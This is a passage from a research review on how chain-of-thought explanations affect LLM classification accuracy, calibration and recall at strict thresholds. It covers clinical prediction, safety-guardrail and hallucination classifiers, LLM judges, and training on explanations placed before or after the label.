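For the third analysis, OpenAI's o3 model checked the explanations that four models wrote when predicting death in hospital or diagnosing a disease. It found unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and in 23–28% of those from the other three. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly on questions and answers, also left out important facts in 87.8% of its explanations, while the others did so in 3% or fewer. A clinician reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged, but this does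 not show how many errors o3 missed. In some cases, a model treated a past illness as a current one, which has the same effect as the wrong cue in the worked example above.

Explaining first does not always make classification of biomedical text worse. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had four open models decide from abstracts whether articles belonged in reviews of 15 drug topics. Chain of thought raised the average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for labels unrelated to the truth and 1 for perfect labels, from 0.171 to 0.188, with improvements on 12 of the 15 topics. Both values are low, and the two prompts also differed in wording and answer format. The inputs averaged only about 180 to 270 words, so an explanation had less to omit or distort than with a long patient record.

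### Asking for the evidence before or after the label

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for both a label and supporting quotations, and changed only the order so that the wording of the request would not affect the label. They gave the models 300 items from each of five datasets, with four or six worked examples in the prompt. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

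| Task | Label only | Label, then quotations | Quotations, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers about a short text (MultiRC) | 89.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| Checking scientific claims (SciFact) | 84.3% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| Detecting personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 77.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Comparing medical treatments (Evidence Inference) | 80.9% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Checking health claims (HealthFC) | 73.3% | 83.5% | 78.3% |

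GPT-4 did better on four of the five datasets when it gave the label first, and the researchers report significant differences on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. Gemini showed no significant difference on any of them. On WikiAttack, the dataset closest to content moderation, GPT-4 scored 4.7 points lower and Gemini 3.8 points lower when they gave the quotations first.

Evidence Inference is the exception, but its score leaves out many failures. When GPT-4 was asked to quote the article before labelling, 40% of its outputs contained no matching passage. The 88.8% accuracy covers only the remaining 179 items, 159 of which GPT-4 labelled correctly. If the 121 failures counted as errors, accuracy would be 53%. HealthFC has the same problem, with 15% of outputs unusable. The experiment is also a narrow test of explaining, because copying a passage involves none of the inference that a free explanation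 can contain.

### Tasks where deliberation also harms people

Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they think aloud, and Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used them to look for weaknesses of chain of thought. They chose six such tasks and found significant losses on three, all of which are forms of classification or recognition. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the three as follows:

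- judging whether strings of letters follow an artificial grammar, after seeing examples but no rules
- recognising a face among others that fit the same description
- learning labels that follow a pattern with exceptions

The largest gap Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 percentage points, between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Because these are different models, reasoning alone doesn't account for the gap.

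In all three tasks, the useful information is hard to put into words. "Brown hair and a round face" may fit every face in the set, and a model that writes this description first may rely on it instead of the finer detail in the image. Similarly, a simple rule stated in an explanation will mislabel the exceptions. Chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks, so a human weakness is only a rough guide to a model's.

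Overriding a quick association can also be an advantage when the association is a stereotype rather than a statistical pattern that the label follows. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same loss on artificial grammars and examines whether reasoning also changes the associations that implicit bias tests measure. It finds that reasoning reduces such bias, but only in some cases.

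### Results from 2026 on reasoning models

Many newer models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes on the same parameters. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and with Qwen3 32B to test how far a source sways a model's judgement. Sources that backed a claim with spurious numbers swayed all four models about as much as sources with a plausible method. Thinking did not correct this error in any of the models, with about 1,900 trials per condition.

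Results on implied meaning vary with the kind of implication. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on simple physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" literally. They count "some guests left" as true even if all of them left, whereas most listeners would take "some" to mean "not all". The paper had predicted this difference, expecting thinking to weaken inferences that a particular word normally carries and improve those that depend on the situation.

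Longer reasoning does not reliably help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe, long reasoning was associated with wrong answers and moderate reasoning worked best. Models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a justification, which the researchers countered by having them reason first and then match the result to an option. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that across many studies, accuracy likewise rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It also notes that some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, so their "direct" baselines still include reasoning.

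*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined when the benefit arises by estimating, at each step of Qwen3 models' responses, how likely the model was to finish with a correct answer. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Few of the additional successes came from responses that started badly and recovered. On easier datasets, the written reasoning had little influence on the answer.

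The newest models named in these comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In the nine-model table, a short explanation changed GPT-5.2's scores by at most 1.3 points, so the effect may shrink as direct labelling improves, though one model is not enough to establish a trend. However, longer reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on sarcasm from 82.8% to 86.5%.

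### Features that predict a gain or a loss

The best-supported predictor of a gain is that the label depends on intermediate results, such as a sum or a chain of logical rules. More than a thousand published comparisons support this, and the experiments with written plans support a specific mechanism for it. A classifier that has to add up doses or check several policy conditions should therefore benefit more than one that judges tone, although none of these studies tested that directly.

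Explaining first is likely to lower accuracy when the model does not have the labelling criteria in words, as with artificial grammars, similar faces and the question types in TREC. The evidence is moderate because it covers different kinds of tasks but few datasets. For TREC at least, the prompt seems to be as much of a problem as the task, since four examples turned Qwen3-8B's loss into a gain of almost 10 points.

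The clinical results suggest that direct labelling also works better on long, dense inputs. Most of the 95 models scored lower when they explained first, but the scores cover more than classification, and the link between the drop and input length or missing concepts is only a correlation.

In these results, the number of labels is a poor predictor of whether explaining helps. Explaining hurt most models on TREC, which has six labels, and helped most on AG News, which has four. The theory that treats a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices depends instead on how many possibilities a model must tell apart on the way to a label. That number is hard to know in advance, which limits the theory's use for choosing a method.

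Whether a task is subjective is also a weak predictor of whether explaining first will help. On the same 1,400 tweets, explaining first improved sarcasm detection by 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B and worsened it by 21.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect depended more on how skewed each model's direct answers were than on the task. Detecting hateful memes also requires reading implied meaning, but explaining first did worse than direct labelling there until Mei and colleagues designed a training method for it. When explanations produce a large gain on a two-label task, it helps to first check how often the direct labeller gives each answer.

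## Confidence, thresholds and false alarms

A model's accuracy depends on the threshold used to choose between labels, and a moderation service often needs a stricter threshold than the default. Explaining before labelling tends to raise accuracy at the default threshold but lower recall at a strict one.

### Reading a score from the label tokens

A safety classifier's score is the share that "unsafe" receives of the total probability of the two label tokens:

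s = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

If the two labels have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24, with 0.04 left for all other tokens, the score is 0.75. The default rule flags an input when its score is above 0.5, so it always chooses the more probable label.

Most messages on an ordinary service are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. If 1% of a million daily messages break the rules, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 49,500 messages, about five times the number of real violations. With a 1% false positive rate, it wrongly flags 9,900. Chegini and colleagues at Apple give an example from hallucination detection, where a classifier checks whether a model's answer agrees with its source documents. Each false alarm makes the system write the answer again, which takes more time and computation.

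The invented scores below show how one classifier can be more accurate than another but have lower recall at a 1% false positive rate. Both classifiers score the same 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs.

| Classifier | Score | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 20 | 1 |
| A | 0.98 | 70 | 5 |
| A | 0.02 | 10 | 94 |
| B | 0.80 | 45 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 35 | 14 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 85 |

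At a threshold of 0.5, classifier A labels 184 of the 200 inputs correctly (92%) and classifier B labels 165 correctly (82.5%). A 1% limit on the false positive rate allows one benign input to be flagged. To meet that limit, A's threshold has to rise above 0.98, where A flags only 20 harmful inputs (20% recall). B's threshold has to rise above 0.60, where recall is 45%. Classifier A still has the higher ROC-AUC, 0.92 compared with 0.85, because false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range that ROC-AUC covers.

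Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them cannot improve it. If classifier A gave 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 instead of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02, its recall would be the same. Classifier A loses recall because five benign inputs have the same score as most of the harmful ones, not because its scores are extreme.

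### Accuracy and strict recall in *Reasoning's Razor*

Chegini and colleagues tested 11 models on two tasks. Safety classification means labelling a user's request or another model's response as safe or unsafe. Hallucination detection means checking whether retrieved text supports an answer to a question. They used nine test sets for safety and six for hallucinations.

Eight of the models had no special training for either task. Five were ordinary language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for safety on about 127,000 examples from GuardReasoner, a moderation system whose training data includes written reasoning. The other two were the 8B and 70B versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

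The ordinary models were prompted to reason before classifying when reasoning was on, and to give only the classification when it was off. In the reasoning models, an empty reasoning section turned reasoning off. The table shows averages across the test sets for some of the models, weighted by test set size.

| Task and model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, explanation-first | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, explanation-first |
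|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Safety, K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

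Across 19 model-task pairs, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 but lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19, by between 1 and 26 points. When the fine-tuned safety model explained first, it caught 76.9% of unsafe inputs at its default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe inputs.

The gap in recall between direct labelling and reasoning narrows as more false positives are allowed. At a 5% false positive rate, the fine-tuned safety model's recall was 62.6% with direct labelling and 46.0% with reasoning. Lynx-8B did slightly better with reasoning, at 60.5% compared with 59.0%.

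Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves ROC-AUC. Their averages support this for hallucination detection, where ROC-AUC rose for seven of ten models, but on safety it fell for seven of nine. For the fine-tuned safety model it fell from 0.884 to 0.855 even though accuracy rose. Some of that accuracy gain probably came from the default threshold being a better fit for scores produced after an explanation, rather than from the model separating safe and unsafe inputs better. A service that tuned the threshold for direct labels might get part of that gain without explanations.

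Na found a similar gap in 2026. A small classifier that outputs only labels had a recall of 44.8% at a 1% false positive rate, while a larger model that reasons first had 10.1%. Both were trained on the GuardReasoner data, but their architectures differ, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Na also trained the same base model with and without reasoning, which isolates the effect of reasoning, but reported F1 for that comparison rather than recall at a strict threshold.

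### How an explanation makes errors more confident

To trace the confident errors, Chegini and colleagues stopped the model after each token of its explanation, appended the opening of the label field and read the score. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a safe request a 9% probability of being unsafe before any reasoning, and this climbed to 99% by the end of the explanation. In each of four combinations of model and task, the average probability of the wrong label across false positives rose steadily towards certainty.

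These averages cover only inputs that the model ended up mislabelling, so some rise was inevitable. Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms at the default threshold. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs when it labelled directly. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, for a total of 453. But its average recall at a 1% false positive rate fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%.

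The distribution of scores helps to explain this. Most of the fine-tuned model's direct scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while most of its scores after an explanation were below 0.1 or above 0.9. To spread out the extremes, the researchers plotted log(p / (1 − p)) for each score p, which is 0 for a score of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. On this scale, more of QwQ-32B's scores lay far from the middle with reasoning, for both safe and unsafe inputs. When more safe inputs get very high scores, the threshold has to rise further to exclude them, and it then excludes many unsafe inputs too.

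In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) propose a cause they call implicit answer conditioning. The explanation has usually stated or implied the answer before the model reaches the answer field. The probability of the answer mostly reflects how well it fits the explanation, so a wrong answer can receive a high probability when the explanation is also wrong.

They tested this idea on a vision-language model that answered questions about images. They hid every mention of the model's answer in its explanation, then recalculated the probability of that same answer. They measured how well the probability separated right answers from wrong ones using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if every wrong answer gets a lower probability than every right one and about 0 if the ranking is random. The ratio was 0.50 without an explanation and 0.14 with one. Hiding the answer brought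 it back to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random tokens brought it only to 0.21. Explaining first tended to raise the answer's probability whether or not the answer was correct. Longer explanations came with lower probabilities, so length does not account for the rise.

In one plain classification task, the model names the breed of a pet in a photograph. Explaining first lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2% and its prediction rejection ratio from 0.71 to 0.23.

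The effect varies between models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that uncertainty in the answer tokens did not usefully predict errors in one vision-language reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but still did in another, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. In both, uncertainty in the reasoning text predicted errors better than uncertainty in the answer. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, a higher answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

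Another part of the problem is that each score depends on a single explanation. Suppose a model reads a benign meme as hateful in 10% of its explanations and a hateful meme as hateful in 95%. It scores a meme 0.99 after a hateful reading and 0.01 after a harmless one. On one run in ten, the benign meme gets 0.99, which is as high as any hateful meme can score. If the scores are averaged over many explanations, the benign meme gets about 0.11 and the hateful one about 0.94, so a threshold can easily separate them.

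Na sampled new explanations from a reasoning classifier and took a majority vote, which changed the label on about 5% of inputs. These changes may hardly affect accuracy, but they matter to a service that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign inputs.

### The CovidQA exception

On CovidQA, a hallucination test built from questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false positive rate there, which was 2.4% at the default threshold with reasoning. Few faithful answers got a high score, so the threshold did not have to rise much to reach 1%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the corresponding rate was 27.6%, and reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 54.0% to 23.6%.

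Other models partly fit this account. With reasoning, recall on CovidQA rose from 44.0% to 79.6% for K2-Think and from 36.2% to 79.4% for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It fell from 68.8% to 57.4% for Lynx-8B, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of faithful answers at its default threshold. So at a strict threshold, explaining first seems safest when the model makes very few false alarms at its default threshold. A service can check its model's false alarm rate on its own benign inputs.

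### Judges that score on a scale

Explanations can also remove useful uncertainty when a model grades on a scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied language models that judge other models' answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A user can take the judge's most probable score or average all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

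Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so averaging shows a slight preference for the first answer. That preference is lost if the judge writes an explanation first and settles on 7 both times.

When the researchers averaged the scores, judging without a chain of thought was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases, which covered four models, two ways of scoring and five sets of human preferences. When the judge scored one answer at a time on RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, dropping the chain of thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. When the researchers used the most probable score instead of the average, GPT-4o was more accurate with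 a chain of thought (85.1%) than without (84.0%). The chain of thought also narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores, from a standard deviation of 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Smaller judge models often needed the explanation when they had to pick the better of two answers without scoring them. On one dataset, the accuracy of the purpose-built judge Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues think comparing two answers is hard for small models, so the reasoning helps them more than the loss of uncertainty hurts.

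### Stated confidence and average calibration

A model can also state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that number with the token probabilities from the same prompt.

| Source of the score | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, explanation-first |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
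| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the model's stated confidence scores, but they were still no better than token probabilities. With stated confidence, recall was zero on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked inputs similarly overall, and the researchers attribute the zero recall to the coarse scale of the stated numbers. If a model labels 4% of safe inputs "unsafe" with a confidence of exactly 95, any threshold will flag either all of those inputs or none of them.

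Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. Across six sets of questions, six reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.9 points for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and 4.2 points for a reasoning version.

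These findings are mostly compatible with the loss of recall. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, which reasoning also improved in the Apple tests. A classifier can also be well calibrated on average and still have poor recall at a strict threshold. Suppose it gives 1,000 inputs a score of 0.99, and 980 of them are harmful. Its confidence is only one percentage point too high. But if the service has 1,000 benign inputs in total, flagging this group would produce a false positive rate of 2%. If the limit is 1%, the classifier cannot flag any of the group, so it misses all 980 harmful inputs.

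Yoon and colleagues mainly compared long, exploratory reasoning with a more straightforward kind, since the ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve as their reasoning went on. When the researchers edited the reasoning model's text to remove the alternatives it had considered and its changes of direction, its calibration gap on the trivia questions grew from 4.2 to 16.1 points. With no reasoning at all, the gap was 15.0. A short explanation that argues for one label may therefore not improve calibration at all.

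Some disagreement remains about how well reasoning models judge their own answers. Welch and colleagues asked vision-language models whether their answers were correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. On all four datasets, this score separated right from wrong answers less well in a reasoning-trained Qwen model than in the ordinary version answering directly. Prompting the ordinary version to reason improved this separation on two datasets and worsened it on the other two.

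### Recovering recall at a strict threshold

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to label an input "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. Chegini and colleagues tried levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, when the models reasoned before labelling, the 90% instruction raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction had less effect on direct labelling, which still had higher recall overall.

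Averaging the direct and explained scores with equal weight worked better. Suppose a benign input scores 0.30 directly but 0.99 after a misleading explanation, while a harmful input scores 0.80 directly and 0.99 after an explanation. The explained scores are tied, but the averages are about 0.65 and 0.90, so the harmful input ranks higher. On CovidQA, averaging gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, higher than either method alone.

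Chegini and colleagues report that averaging matched or beat the better method in all their hallucination tests. In their safety tests on the five ordinary models, averaging had higher recall than either method for three models but lower recall than direct labelling for the other two, by 1.7 and 3.1 points. Its accuracy was never more than a point below the better method's. Since a direct label takes only a token or two, averaging adds little computation to a classifier that already explains first.

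Another option is to sample several answers and use the share that agree as the confidence score. Welch and colleagues found that this worked well with reasoning on visual mathematics problems, where the prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.68. On the pet photographs it fell from 0.53 to 0.26, and the probability of a direct label was still a much better guide, at 0.71. With two labels and ten samples, agreement has only 11 possible values, so it is as coarse as stated confidence. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence is unlikely to help much. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

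A developer with access to a model's internal activations can estimate confidence without using label probabilities. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from these activations whether the model's verdict is correct. They used it on judges that reason before their verdict. For Llama 70B on questions with objectively correct answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.5 points with the probe, 13.1 with stated confidence and about 20 with repeated sampling. The probe also needed about a tenth as much computation as sampling.

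On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probe's confidence estimates were too low and often less well calibrated than the judges' stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues think low estimates may suit uses where false positives are especially harmful, but they measured calibration, not recall at 1% false positives. Mei and colleagues address the problem during training, with a reward that includes the model's uncertainty after it has written its explanation.

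## Training on explanations placed before or after the label

Developers can also fine-tune a classifier on explanations instead of only asking for them in the prompt. This can raise or lower accuracy, depending largely on whether the explanation comes before or after the label in the training text.

Few labelled datasets include explanations, so a larger "teacher" model usually writes them, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce them. The teacher is often given the correct label so that its explanation supports that label. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), for example, an 8-billion-parameter teacher is given a patient's history and true diagnosis, then writes reasoning that leads to the diagnosis. A 1.5-billion-parameter student learns to produce the reasoning and the diagnosis from the history alone. In one version, a filter deletes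 phrases that mention the "ground truth", because the student will not have it.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens of the target text. For an input *x*, an explanation *z* and a label *y*, the losses are:

- Direct labelling: −log p(y | x)
- Explanation-first: −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)
- Label-first: −log p(y | x) − log p(z | x, y)

Label-first training keeps the loss term used in direct labelling, which trains the model to predict the label from the input alone, and adds a term for the explanation. When the explanation comes first, the model is trained to predict the label from the input and the explanation together.

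### The mismatch between training and use

In explanation-first training, the model predicts each label after an explanation by a writer who knew the correct label. The explanation usually reveals the label, so the model can learn to predict the label from the explanation and make little use of the input. After training, the model has to write its own explanation without being given the label. If that explanation supports the wrong label, the model will probably output that label.

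Suppose that 99% of the time, a trained model outputs the label the explanation supports. With the teacher's explanations, it is right on 99% of inputs. If its own explanations support the correct label on only 75% of inputs, its accuracy in use falls to 74.5%.

Human-written explanations have the same problem when the writers know the label. In e-SNLI, the network that predicted labels from explanations did much better with human explanations than with generated ones. Mei and colleagues found that human-written explanations failed as a warm-up for hateful-meme detection.

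The model learns something about the label from the explanation term, because it has to learn which arguments go with which inputs. But even if it learned this perfectly, a single explanation would hide how uncertain the label is. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% risk of a disease and another 100 have a 20% risk. A direct classifier that has learned these risks scores the patients 0.6 and 0.2, for a ROC-AUC of 0.71. For an explanation-first model that has learned them equally well, 60% of the explanations for high-risk patients and 20% of those for low-risk patients favour a diagnosis of the disease. Each patient then scores close to 1 or 0, depending on which explanation the model generates, and ROC-AUC falls to 0.58. Averaging each patient's scores over many explanations would bring it back to 0.71.

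### Predicting dementia from health records

Su and colleagues found that models trained to explain before labelling were much worse at predicting dementia than models trained on labels alone. Their data came from UK Biobank, a British health research database, and covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 had developed dementia. The model had to predict whether a person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years, using earlier diagnoses, cognitive tests and lifestyle data. The records were sparse, averaging 17.7 of 1,167 possible entries.

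OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the training explanations. It received each record and its actual outcome, with instructions to explain the outcome from evidence in the record without stating the label. The explanations came in two versions, a paragraph of six to eight sentences and a set of three short steps. The student models were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The 504 configurations combined the three target formats with different amounts of training data, learning rates, student models and ways of picking tokens.

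| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Free explanation, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Stepwise explanation, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

Even the best explanation-first configuration scored below the median label-only configuration, which reached 0.755. More data did not close the gap. When the training set grew from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples, mean ROC-AUC rose by 0.064 with labels alone (from 0.707 to 0.771), but by only 0.030 with free explanations and not significantly with stepwise ones. Using a student model with a stronger emphasis on reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with labels alone (0.750 vs. 0.719), but worse when it wrote a free explanation first (0.587 vs. 0.620).

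On the 853 test records, the best label-only model made 124 errors at its default threshold (85.5% accuracy), and the best model with free explanations made 198 (76.8%). Always predicting "no dementia" would be right about 78% of the time. The label-only model raised 26 false alarms, while the model with explanations raised 86, often because it predicted dementia from smoking, a high body mass index or weak cognitive scores alone. It also missed people with dementia who had diabetes, depression and high blood pressure, because their records contained no explicit dementia code.

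The instructions given to the teacher, GPT-5.4, may have encouraged both mistakes. It had to explain how the record could plausibly lead to dementia for people who later developed it, and why the record lacked strong warning signs for everyone else. The same smoking habit could therefore count as evidence in one explanation and as too weak to matter in another. Su and colleagues argue that a medically plausible explanation may cite risk factors that are common in both groups, so a student that learns to reproduce it may not learn what distinguishes the groups.

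A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. Average ratings ranged from 7.0 to 8.67, which the researchers consider high. Factual errors are therefore an unlikely cause of the loss, but the ratings do not measure whether an explanation helps distinguish future patients from healthy people.

As a second check, Su and colleagues put five worked examples with explanations into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned. Mean ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.552 when the models answered directly and 0.563 when they reasoned without examples. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations contain useful information. But each example also included a patient's record and a final probability, and the experiment did not test the same examples without explanations. The records and probabilities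 may have produced some or all of the gain.

The clearest evidence comes from changing the order. With the label in front of the same free explanation, ROC-AUC recovered in both students.

| Student | Label only | Explanation-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The loss therefore came from making the label depend on the explanations, not from training on them. In this test, label-only training outperformed explanation-first training by 0.044 and 0.095. The average gap across the larger experiment was 0.13, so the size of the loss depends on the settings.

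Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict heart disease and stroke, with one run for each target format. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with explanations first. At the default threshold, the explanation-first model did better, flagging 21 of the 171 people who became ill, while the label-only model flagged 5. Their F1 scores were 0.181 and 0.056. The label-only model ranked people better but rarely gave anyone a score above 0.5, so a lower threshold could help it flag more people. For dementia, labels alone gave a higher average F1, at 0.332 compared with 0.284 and 0.291.

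### Explanations written towards a known answer

In mathematics, showing a teacher model the answer can harm the student model trained on its solutions, even when every solution is correct. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems under two conditions. In one it saw only the problem, and in the other it also saw the correct answer and was asked to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

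On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9%. On harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap was 27.2 points. Shortening the solutions written without the answer to match the others did not remove the gap, so length was not the cause.

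Solutions that the teacher wrote with the answer in view tended to state it early and then justify it. The students learned to do the same, even though they had no known answer to work from, and they failed more often to finish a solution. Most of the harm came from asking the teacher to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive the result first, the gap on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, the gap was about 1 point.

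The dementia study instructed GPT-5.4 to justify a given outcome, which resembles the harmful kind of instruction. One remedy is to hide the label from the teacher model and keep only the explanations that lead to the correct label. This filter is weaker with two labels than with open-ended maths answers, because a bad explanation can easily lead to the correct label by chance.

The harm may also be limited to tasks that need a long derivation. On MMLU and GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, Lee and colleagues found no difference between the two students beyond noise. But both students had trained on mathematics, so this comparison does not test explanations written for multiple-choice questions.

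### Small models on commonsense questions

Training models to explain before giving the label has also produced higher accuracy than training on labels alone. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) fine-tuned three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, elementary science and physical comparisons. The teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer to write the explanations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three datasets.

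| Student | Label only | Explanation-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 67.7% | 70.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.1% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.2% |

In all nine pairings of student and dataset, explanation-first training beat training on labels alone, and label-first training beat explanation-first by 0.6 to 9.0 points. A label-first student can stop after the label, so it gets this extra accuracy without writing an explanation at inference.

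To find out what the students were learning, Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each explanation. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and never by more than 3, when the shuffled text came after the label, but it fell by 25 to 54 points when the text came before. Gemma-2B scored 20.5% on the physical comparisons, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer.

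The researchers also replaced some of the words with a placeholder. Hiding up to about 20% of them made little difference in either order. With 60% hidden, label-first students still did better than students trained on labels alone, but explanation-first students did worse. Beyond 60%, the label-first advantage disappeared. Explanation-first students trained on heavily masked text often wrote long runs of placeholders before the label, sometimes up to the length limit.

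Extra computation accounted for only part of the gain. GPT-2 did better when trained with a fixed sequence of meaningless tokens before the label than with the label alone, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens and declined with longer sequences. Training on meaningless tokens did not match training on real explanations at any length.

Students trained with only 15 tokens from each explanation after the label did about as well as those trained with the full text, even when the tokens were in random order. These were the tokens estimated to influence the label most, out of an average of about 36. Words that crowd workers picked as important gave a smaller gain, and the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer gave none. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question with its answer, such as "strength" in a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw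 a baseball faster.

### Why explaining first helped there and hurt in dementia prediction

In both studies the teacher knew the label, so the mismatch between training and use does not by itself explain why some students improved and others got worse. Several differences between the studies probably contributed, but neither study tested them separately.

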